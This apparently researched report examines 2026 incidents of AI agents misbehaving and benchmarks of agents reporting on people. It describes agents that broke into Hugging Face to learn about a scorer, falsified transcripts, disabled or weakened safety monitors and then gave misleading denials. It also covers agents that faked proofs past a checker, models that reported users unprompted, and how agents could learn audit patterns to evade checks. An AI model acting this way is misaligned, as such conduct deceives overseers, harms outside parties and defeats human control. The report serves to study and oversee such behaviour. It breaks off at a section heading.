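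Several headlines omitted this doubt. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* implies access, concealment and intent, although the article reports that Asymmetric could not establish intent. The Straits Times' headline, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, is similar. Its article also includes OpenAI's reply that most of the activity the company had reviewed was routine research, and that its models often use government sites as authoritative sources.

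### The Hugging Face breach

More is known about the agents' motives in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because outsiders read the agents' reasoning. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an AI safety research organisation.

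OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work without internet access or contact with one another. But they shared a service for installing software, and some of them noticed traces of other agents' downloads there, which was passive observation. The agents then turned the service into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack.

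According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data" and credentials for the company's messaging platform. A few agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Nobody had authorised this, and METR found that the agents recognised it as outside their task. They joined in because they expected the results to help the group.

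METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to find answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts (the records of what they did) and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

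OpenAI, with a slightly different emphasis, names attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. It says its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On either account, the agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test, and Hugging Face's data mattered to them only for that purpose.

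The agents also tried to hide some of what they did. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% (96 of roughly 1,300) falsified some entries. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, and most of it consisted of obvious tests. Some agents also looked for ways to erase earlier entries, but METR found no evidence that any had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the study period.

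In the cases METR saw, the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. The Indian Express, reporting Arora's remarks, wrote that roughly one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records "to hide what they'd done". That account treats interest in tampering as an attempt and omits that the intended target was the scorer.

A false transcript misleads investigators whatever the aim behind it. METR could not rule out that it had missed better falsifications, which would have been harder to find. OpenAI also chose the dates to investigate and could redact non-public information, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

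### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI reported two cases in which its coding agents weakened the monitoring of AI systems inside the company. Both agents kept information from their overseers, though neither was spying on anybody.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the first case. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent was not allowed to post anything while it searched. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent first decided, correctly, that the ban on posting did not cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent under its direction agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings,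 but no person received them. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, which was true but left out the order to turn off the alerts.

The second case, dated 6 October, involved GPT-6 Astra. A user asked the agent to copy part of a system from existing code without changing the user's own tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the work to a third agent, it weakened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Astra and the third agent then took the phrase as permission to drop the monitor, and they replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

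Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, Astra answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The word "enabled" could be an evasion or just loose phrasing, but OpenAI calls the answer false.

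OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity level, and its systems did not automatically stop either run. It listed no outside party as affected, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. OpenAI had also seen several agents launch new software with monitoring switched off, so the company could still watch the agents but not the software they had launched. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer to check its coding agents' actions, and has since told it to block attempts to disable this monitoring.

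The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents considered keeping the safeguards "but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that this may be an example of what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence, or too much determination to finish a job. OpenAI's explanation describes the agents' reasoning but doesn't account for it. The Sol agent had already interpreted its instruction correctly, and OpenAI cannot say why it then settled on the worse interpretation.

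The company also does not know whether the models fail to grasp why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. To find out, it plans to build paired evaluations, rerun agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activity. A good pair of tests would give agents the same coding job in two versions, one obstructed by a safety monitor and the other by something neutral, such as a speed gauge. Carelessness would be enough to explain the removals if agents removed both obstacles equally often, but not if they removed the monitor more often.

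### NewCore's account of Grok Bot

The evidence about Grok Bot, the agent whose training the Irish regulator interrupted, comes from NewCore, which sells security for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the findings. In late November, NewCore published claims that two Grok Bots had made 31 attempts in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts, including e-mail, calendars and Slack. None of the attempts reached any employee data. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that one owner had told a bot four times not to act on its own, and that the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

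NewCore also said that Grok Bot denied the attempts and found no record of them when it checked its history. If so, the missing record is a more serious fault than the denial, because an agent that relies on an incomplete history can give a false answer without meaning to mislead. Astra's denial is less likely to be due to ignorance, because Astra had considered whether to keep the monitor before dropping it.

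The day after NewCore's post, xAI, which makes Grok Bot, added a setting that lets a team's administrators turn off messages the agent sends unprompted. The feature is on by default. This supports NewCore's general claim that the agent acts without being asked, but not its claims about the number of attempts, the denial or the missing record. Those claims come only from NewCore, a vendor that benefits when companies worry about agents.

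### Which incidents show what

| Incident | Passive observation | Unauthorised access | Concealment | Intent to deceive people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health websites | No | Yes | None known | None known |
| 55 websites | No, though most of the data was public | Probably, at some unreleased test sites | Some records erased or out of reach | Undetermined |
| Hugging Face | Briefly, at the start | Yes | False entries in about 7% of transcripts | None found, as the target was a scorer |
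| Weakened monitoring | No | No, as the agents changed code they were working on | Yes | Undetermined |
| Grok Bot, according to NewCore | No | Attempts only | False denial and missing record | Undetermined |

None of these incidents is mainly passive observation. Even fetching a public page sends the site a request that its owner can log. The closest examples are the agents that noticed one another's downloads and Muse's reading of Signal messages from a phone's notifications. None of the incidents clearly matches Variant D.

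The record also does not establish that any agent intended to deceive people. In the one case where outsiders could read the agents' reasoning at length, they found a plan to deceive a machine. Astra's denial looks most like a lie to a person, but it is one answer to one question, and OpenAI is still trying to explain it.

### How long disclosure took

Between May and July, OpenAI's agents also left notes for one another on other people's old wikis and abandoned sites, though they had permission only to browse, not to post. The Express Tribune (2026), in a report based on Reuters' work, notes that this was closer to spam than to hacking. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed most of this in September, making it one of the slower disclosures.

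| Incident | Activity | Who reported it | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health websites | June | OpenAI, to the government | 10 September, reaching the cyber security department on the 15th | 77 to 106 days |
| Message boards on outside websites | May to July | Independent researchers | Early September | One to four months |
| 55 websites | March to 20 September | Asymmetric | 28 September | 8 days to nearly seven months |
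| Hugging Face | Main attack from 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July, with OpenAI's role public on the 21st | 5 and 10 days |
| Weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | 20 October | 17 and 14 days |

These delays include both the time taken to notice a problem and the time taken to disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, disclosure was quick. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected it to the attack on the 20th and went public on the 21st. Noticing took much longer than the table suggests, because an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know this. Hugging Face had cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on the 16th, before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

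The Australian government waited longest for a direct warning. At least 72 days passed between the access in June and OpenAI's first e-mail, although OpenAI may not have known about the access for part of that time. The company sent the e-mail to a public address, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, and it took another five days to reach the people responsible for cyber security. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded better, and says it is working on a standard for such disclosures.

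More late disclosures are likely. OpenAI is searching 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. It has told over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity, though some of them may learn that an agent only read their public pages.

### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

Any rate drawn from these cases depends heavily on which agents are counted, as the Hugging Face figures show. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. They were 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board. Among the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, METR found that over 90% joined in.

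These percentages don't apply to agents in ordinary use, because the agents in the test were asked to break into software, many of the tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, in October, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave an impossible task to agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to see whether, with safeguards switched on, they would behave as OpenAI's agents had. The company often told them never to stop or give up. The agents tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research non-profit, and used false identities to ask its staff for answers. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI both say the agents reached no private data. The experiment shows what such agents may do under pressure, but it didn't measure how often users create that kind of pressure.

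The other cases involved more ordinary work, such as collecting health statistics or copying code. They suggest that agents can exceed their permissions even when no one has asked them to hack. The cases came to light in different ways. A user happened to ask Astra the right question, and a reminder revealed what Muse was doing. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that researchers who looked for the message boards by different methods identified 18 sites, 23 sites and at least ten, and believe there are more.

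OpenAI's prominence is also hard to interpret, because its agents may misbehave more than others or more people may be looking at them. Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, but a company that never searches its records won't find any to report. METR acknowledged that its researchers knew their writing might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy non-profit, is "confident" that many more incidents never become public. He is probably right, but his confidence doesn't establish how many there are.

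An estimate would need two numbers that nobody outside the companies has. If k is the number of known incidents, N the number of tasks that agents performed, and d the share of incidents that somebody detects, the rate per task is roughly

p = k / (N × d).

The known facts about the two cases of weakened monitoring are consistent with very different incident rates. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI's agents had performed a million comparable tasks and the company detected half of all such incidents, the rate would be four in a million. If they had performed 10,000 tasks and the company detected 5% of incidents, the rate would be four in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher.

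The detection rate also differs between kinds of behaviour. Arora lists four that current monitoring is likely to miss: slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination that is visible only across a group, agents editing their own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Variant D is an example of the last, since reading the audit logs triggers no alert and d would be close to zero. Few cases would be known even if this happened every night.

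## Do AI agents report on people or on one another?

In experiments, AI agents have reported on both people and other agents. Some models report on the people they are helping without being told to, and nearly all will if the operator gives them the right system prompt. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, agents also exposed other agents that were cheating. Researchers can measure how often agents report in experiments, but not from real incidents, because only in experiments do they know how many agents had something to report. However, these rates vary greatly with the documents, tools and instructions the agents receive.

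### How SurveilBench works

Jeong and colleagues, who defined agentic surveillance, built a benchmark called SurveilBench to measure it. It has 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, education and policing. Each scenario has 11 documents written by GPT-5.5: five with evidence of an issue, five routine office papers, and a contact list with managers, legal staff, regulators and journalists. In 303 scenarios there is something an agent might report. The other 27 are harmless versions of some of these.

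The 303 scenarios cover three kinds of risk.

- Public risk (90 scenarios) means serious harm that may justify going to an outside authority. Jeong and colleagues based these scenarios on real events, such as Purdue Pharma's marketing of the opioid OxyContin.
- Organisational risk (105) means a problem that the institution can handle itself, such as an employee who uses company computers for a personal project.
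- Personal risk (108) concerns private matters, such as a job search, a religious affiliation or a holiday planned during working hours. Here, the report itself may do the harm.

In one public-risk scenario, HarborCell Energy sells home batteries that have caught fire and burned people. The agent has to piece together a cover-up that isn't explicit in any document. The evidence is an internal memo concluding that the company must notify the authorities, a log of the affected units and the missed filing, and a chat record in which a manager asks an AI assistant to avoid the words "fire" and "recall".

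The agent's task is only to summarise the documents. It has several tools, including one that sends e-mail. In the baseline test, the agent's system prompt includes an instruction to carry out tasks according to its values, but nothing about reporting. Jeong and colleagues ran each scenario three times with each of ten models.

### Reports without instructions

The paper's abstract and results seem inconsistent about how often agents reported. According to the abstract, several models, "such as Gemini 3.1 Pro", report users in "at least 3–30% of cases" without explicit instructions. In the results, Gemini 3.1 Pro reports in more than 90% of scenarios, and GLM 5.1 in more than 35%.

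The higher figures count any run in which the agent sent at least one reporting e-mail to someone inside or outside the institution, about either the user or the employer. The abstract gives its range only for reports on users and does not define a "case". This difference in counting is too small to explain the gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to a government body about the employee in 61% of personal-risk runs. If "at least" is read literally, the abstract's range is a minimum, which fits the results but badly understates how often this model sends reports. The detailed tables support the higher figure, showing that Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a report in every organisational-risk run and wrote to the press in 92.8% of public-risk runs.

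Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reported without instructions, but only in a small percentage of scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 mini sent no reports, although OpenAI's content moderation stopped the two GPT models from processing 35 of the 303 scenarios.

The models also differed in whom they told. The table gives baseline reporting rates, in per cent, for three of them.

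| Model | Public risk, to a government body | Organisational risk, to anyone | Personal risk, about the employee, to a government body | Personal risk, about the employee, internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 100.0 | 61.4 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 10.2 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

Jeong and colleagues designed the organisational scenarios so that an internal report would be the natural choice. GLM 5.1 nearly always kept these reports inside the institution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to a government body every time, even though the report amounted to somebody using an office computer for a hobby. In the personal-risk scenarios, GLM 5.1 told someone at the institution about the employee's private affairs in almost a fifth of runs. In the hospital of variant C, it might sometimes have told the managers about a job-seeker unprompted.

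### Reports on the employer

Many of the e-mails that Gemini 3.1 Pro sent in personal-risk scenarios accused the employer of spying on its staff, which Jeong and colleagues call reverse surveillance. The model reported the employer to a government body in 117 of 324 runs (36%). GLM 5.1 did so in three runs and Kimi K2.6 in two. One of Gemini's e-mails had the subject line "referral: potential surveillance of protected labor activity".

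The documents in these scenarios include browser histories, calendar exports and personal chats, so an agent could reasonably infer that somebody had been collecting them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported the employee to a government body in 199 of the same 324 runs, and a single run could contain reports on both the employer and the employee. A complaint about surveillance can also expose the person it is meant to protect if it describes what the employer found out. Some of these e-mails went to addresses that were not on the contact list. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise surveillance as harmful without recognising that its own report has the same effect.

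### Reports on request

Jeong and colleagues next optimised the system prompt for surveillance. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed changes, and an automated process tested them with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, looking for those that produced more correct reports and fewer false ones. After a few rounds, which cost less than $12 in total, the prompt scored perfectly on 18 validation scenarios.

With this prompt, nine of the ten models reported in 75 to 97% of the 303 scenarios, while GPT 5.4 mini reported in fewer than 20%. The process had used only Sonnet 4.6, but the prompt also worked with most other models, so an operator could probably switch models and keep the same prompt. The agents also chose more suitable recipients, because the prompt set out clear rules for escalation. Most reports of public risks went to outside bodies, and most others went to internal recipients. However, an employee looking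 for another job is worse off if a report about it reaches the right manager.

Most models sent no reports about the 27 harmless scenarios, and the rest sent them in fewer than 10% of cases. Jeong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the prompt is precise, but it is weak evidence because they had used all 27 scenarios to tune or validate the prompt.

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether agents would admit to reporting. After a run, they asked four of the models whether the model had contacted anyone about the data, and all four answered truthfully every time. The researchers then added an instruction to answer such questions with a bland assurance about company policy, and the agents admitted to fewer than 10% of their reports. An employee who cannot see the system prompt therefore learns little from an agent's denial.

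### Tests of whistleblowing

Two older benchmarks test only whistleblowing, the disclosure of serious wrongdoing to someone who might stop it. Theo Browne, a software developer, released one of them, SnitchBench, in May 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 4 models might contact the authorities if a prompt encouraged them to take initiative. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes the test, in which the model acts as an internal auditing tool at a drug company and reads that the company has concealed deaths in a clinical trial. One version of the system prompt tells the model to "act boldly in service of your values", even when that conflicts with routine procedures.

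With this prompt and an e-mail tool, Claude Opus 4 contacted the government in every run, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. In July 2025, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported Grok 4's scores as 100% for contacting the government and 80% for the media. But Browne's scoring ignores e-mails within the company. When Willison recreated the test, o4-mini wrote to the compliance and legal departments, which would not count as a report. A low score on SnitchBench may therefore mean that a model reports internally.

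Kushal Agrawal and three colleagues introduced WhistleBench, which has five scenarios, in 2025. They vary the complexity of the task, the moral framing, the workflow instructions and the available tools, and count files that the agent writes without authorisation. Jeong and colleagues ran four models on both benchmarks and on a modified set of real e-mails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model wrote to a government body without instructions to report.

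| Model | SurveilBench, public risk | WhistleBench | SnitchBench | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.0 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 20.0 | 88.8 | 14.3 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro reports consistently across the datasets, although Jeong and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent in general. Sonnet 4.6's reporting rate ranges from 0 to 80%. GLM 5.1 reports much more often than Sonnet 4.6 on WhistleBench but much less often on SnitchBench. A model's reporting rate therefore means little unless the test is named.

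### From test folders to real offices

Willison considers SnitchBench "play-acting". If a prompt tells a model to follow its conscience, the documents describe a crime and an e-mail tool is available, most decent models will do as the prompt suggests. SurveilBench's baseline is a fairer test because its prompt is less leading and its evidence is scattered among routine documents. Still, including a journalist in the contact list makes some outcomes more likely. A real assistant might also need approval before sending anything, though Jeong and colleagues note that many users let agents act without asking permission each time.

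The Enron test uses real messages, but a model may recognise such a famous fraud from its training data. All these tests use only text, whereas a real workspace also contains images and recordings.

Invented folders can show that a model can spot something reportable and, under some conditions, tends to act on it. They reveal much less about false reports, because 92% of SurveilBench's scenarios contain something to report and most real folders do not. Suppose the hospital gives its 1,000 employees an assistant, and each asks it to summarize one folder a day. One folder in a thousand contains evidence of real danger, and the assistant reports it 90% of the time. If the assistant also wrongly reports 1% of harmless folders, the hospital gets about ten false reports a day and fewer than one true report.

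SurveilBench's harmless scenarios could easily fail to reveal an error rate of 1%. Three runs on each of 27 scenarios make 81 runs, and an agent with that error rate would complete all of them without a mistake 44% of the time (0.99⁸¹), if the runs were independent.

### Agents that exposed cheating

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, and did not set out to test whether agents would report one another. They described the outcome in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which appeared on 3 September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak.

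The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents could use a public message board, direct messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the check. The system prompt forbade cheating. The first agent to submit an accepted proof kept the credit, and the problem was then closed to the others.

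The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the checker. An agent could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became a trivial statement while its text stayed the same. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had got false proofs of the other 34 problems past the checker.

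Nine agents dismissed the rules outright, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 resisted, and 62 never noticed. One resister confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report. Others audited the library, organised a boycott or asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit. Paglieri said in Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* that after one agent spoke out publicly, the resistance spread as fast as the cheating and drew in even more agents.

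Of the 38 agents that noticed the cheating, 24 (63%) resisted it. As The Next Web points out, they could do so because they could read one another's work, so cutting off communication would also have removed the audit. Some of the 24 may not have appealed to a human, since the count includes agents that only told others to stop. Nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

The resisters also had their own interests at stake, because every false proof closed a problem that an honest agent might have solved. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sent far more unprompted reports in SurveilBench than any other model. Agents running on a different model might have reported less.

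None of OpenAI's thousands of agents raised the alarm during the attack on Hugging Face, and only about five or six considered it, according to Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas*. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests they may have kept quiet because they were already misbehaving and the group's messages helped them justify it. Their interests also differed from those of the honest agents at Google DeepMind, which were losing problems to agents that cheated. METR found that OpenAI's agents expected the attack to help the group.

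### Hotlines for agents

OpenAI's agents also had no obvious place to send a report. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reports that two hotlines opened in September 2026 to take reports from agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research and one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents with limited internet access. Such an agent can often send only GET requests, the basic command for fetching a web page, so it writes its report into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server reads the report there. Cadena 3 notes that rogue agents had earlier used GET requests to write messages on a German wiki.

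The second service, AI Agent Hotline, is for agents with full internet access. They can file a report with a one-line command and choose to make it public. People can also file reports. Developers can copy prompts from the site that tell an agent to immediately report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misuse of login details.

The hotlines had received three reports from agents when Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* appeared. Two concerned the Hugging Face attack in July and came far too late to stop it. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* lists some ways a hotline could fail. A faulty or hostile agent might flood it with false reports, and rogue agents might learn to block their peers' access to it.

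The hotlines also create a privacy problem, since evidence about an agent can include its user's documents. If the AI assistant on a nurse's laptop reported the one on a pharmacist's laptop, the evidence might include the pharmacist's letters. The evidence would go to outside researchers, whom neither the hospital nor the pharmacist had chosen as overseers.

### Protective reporting and its risks

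The case for protective reporting is strongest when the people in danger cannot find out for themselves. HarborCell's customers do not know about the fires, and an agent that has read the memo and the log may be the only party outside the cover-up that does. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) makes a related argument about companies that build agents. An agent serves at least two parties, the producer and the user, and the producer knows much more than the user about what happens to the user's data. The agent could therefore protect its user by reporting a service that collected data without consent, first to an auditor and eventually to the user and regulators. The paper questions whether reports on the user should be called whistleblowing, since the agent's duty of silence comes from the user's right to privacy.

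The main practical objection is that agents get things wrong. Anthropic warned in 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that this kind of intervention could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. For example, HarborCell's lawyers might have called the regulator that morning without any document in the folder showing it. A human employee could ask a colleague before making an accusation, but in SurveilBench's public-risk scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually wrote to the press.

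Lionel Levine, a professor of mathematics at Cornell University, warns that training agents to watch one another constantly could lead to total automated surveillance, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch. He would prefer developers to build good models of collective behaviour and cooperation into agents.

A hotline does not train agents, so this objection applies mainly to the prompts that developers can copy from AI Agent Hotline and to any future training that rewards agents for catching others. SurveilBench gives the objection some support, because the model most willing to report public dangers was also the most willing to report job searches and political activity. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 reported some public dangers and seldom reported private matters, so the two do not always go together. Levine's alternative also has a problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging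 Face cooperated very well. Any model of good cooperation would have to include refusing to join in such attacks, and perhaps reporting them.

Agents that report serious dangers seem worth having if the operator decides in advance what counts as serious and who receives the report. Clear rules improved the choice of recipient in SurveilBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to governments about minor misconduct when it relied on its own values. The hospital could, for instance, tell its assistants to send evidence of danger to patients to the audit group and to leave everything else in the folder alone. It should also tell the staff about this rule, since the assistants read their folders.

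## Why might covert observation weaken human oversight?

The audit group must still be able to check the hospital's assistants if they send it evidence of danger. Covert observation could weaken such checks in four ways. Overseers cannot correct observation they don't know about. An agent can learn what its overseers check. An agent that watches a network and selects the alerts controls what people see. And whoever directs covert agents can use them to watch the courts, journalists, regulators or rivals meant to restrain that person.

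These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest. The argument about courts and journalists reverses the usual roles, because the agent observes the overseers. That agent may be perfectly obedient.

### Observation the overseer does not know about

If an agent observes more than its overseers believe, they could find out from the agent's reports, from records that somebody reads, or from a complaint by the observed party. If none of these reveals the observation, the overseers will leave the agent as it is, even if they would have stopped it at once had they known.

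The argument is weakest where it assumes that overseers cannot correct behaviour they do not know about. The hospital could have prevented the agent in variant D from reading the audit logs by never giving it permission to open them, even without knowing that the agent was inclined to read them. Broad limits work against unknown behaviour, but someone has to guess which access to refuse, and the right answer changes. Arora told The Indian Express that an agent's scope can grow gradually as it gains tools, without anyone reassessing whether its powers still suit its original task.

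In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent opened the non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI could not correct the behaviour during the 54 days before it noticed, and for another 30 days the Australian government depended on OpenAI to tell it. An agent that only read copied traffic could well go unnoticed for longer.

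Monitoring the agent narrows the gap but may not close it. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which an agent can act. If the agent takes n independent actions, the probability that at least one escapes the monitor is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000. McCann works for a company that offers an alternative to monitoring, and the assumption of independence favours his case. Gaps tend to come in blocks. If the monitor misses 1% of sessions completely and sees everything in the others, the chance that a given session contains an unseen action stays at 1%, however long the session lasts. An unseen action need not be harmful, either. On the other hand, real coverage can be well below 99%. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring,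 as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports.

Even overseers who know about a problem may not correct it. On 27 June, two weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent about 15 minutes after it had reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, Mediafax reports. Ending the secrecy would therefore have given OpenAI a chance to act, but OpenAI might not have acted.

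### Learning what overseers check

Suppose the agent in variant D reads a year of the audit group's logs. The logs show which nights the group checked, which actions it questioned, and which it let pass. This would weaken oversight if the records reveal a pattern, the group keeps to it, the agent remembers it or passes it on, and somebody has a reason to act on it. The group's checks could then find no problems because the agent behaved well only when the group was looking.

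Checks are easier to evade when the agent can predict them. If the group picks one night in ten at random and the agent breaks a rule on 20 nights, the chance that the group misses all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the group checks every tenth night and the agent knows this, the agent can break the rule only on other nights, and the group will miss all 20. Old logs don't help anyone predict randomly chosen nights, but they could show which kinds of action the group tends to question.

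One objection is that passive observation changes nothing by itself. This is true as far as the records go, since every control works as well after the agent has read the logs as before. An October 2026 definition from three US federal bodies, including the NSA, also supports the objection. It describes a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on a task or its measures for human oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. It is doubtful that reading the audit logs would count.

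But the audit group relies on the agent not knowing what the next check will cover, as well as on intact records. If a student reads an exam paper the night before and puts it back, the paper is unchanged, but the marks no longer measure what the student knows. The objection shows that reading the logs does no damage at the time, but later checks may still be worth less.

An agent's aim need not be hidden or elaborate for it to have a use for what it learns through covert observation. Many agents without a hidden aim probably have no such use, including the one that opened the audit logs while looking for error messages and never returned to them. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, and they looked for information about the scorer because they thought it stood in their way. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, the pursuit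 of a high score by unintended means, as a common problem in training and evaluations. It also describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. An agent told to keep its error count low could likewise find it useful to know which errors the auditors count.

The information can also reach others who could use it. OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki to exchange advice on getting around restrictions and hiding their actions, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, which cites Reuters. An intruder who took over the hospital's agent would gain whatever it had stored about the audits.

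No agent is known to have secretly read its human overseers' records, worked out what they check and then adjusted its behaviour, but investigators have seen agents attempt parts of this sequence against an automated scorer. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might adjust its behaviour in a similar way without any access to logs.

### Selecting what people see

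The hospital's analysts cannot read every log entry, so the agent reads them and passes on a few. If the analysts rarely look at the rest and have no other source, the agent controls what they see. Their oversight then suffers if the agent withholds something important. This can happen even when the analysts know that the agent is selecting entries, because they do not know what it has left out.

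*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that escalates alerts only above a strict confidence threshold and files the others in an archive for "optional human review". Analysts who adopted the agent because they were short of time are unlikely to review much of the archive. The agent must also escalate any decision it is highly uncertain about, but this helps only if it is uncertain when it is wrong.

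Ordinary security software already has this power. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on using AI to filter and rank alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions an existing system that imitates analysts' decisions and automatically closes harmless alerts, and counts it among systems with low rates of missed threats. A bad filter could hide an attack long before AI agents existed, so the basic argument is not new.

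Gaps in an agent's screening are harder to find than gaps in a fixed rule. A fixed rule has the same gap every day, and an engineer can find it by reading the rule. An agent chooses its searches separately for each alert, so its gaps can change, and an intruder may be able to influence it with planted text. The agent may also have to judge events that it caused itself, because when it opens files and queries servers, its activity appears in the records it is screening.

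#### How often agents dismiss real attacks

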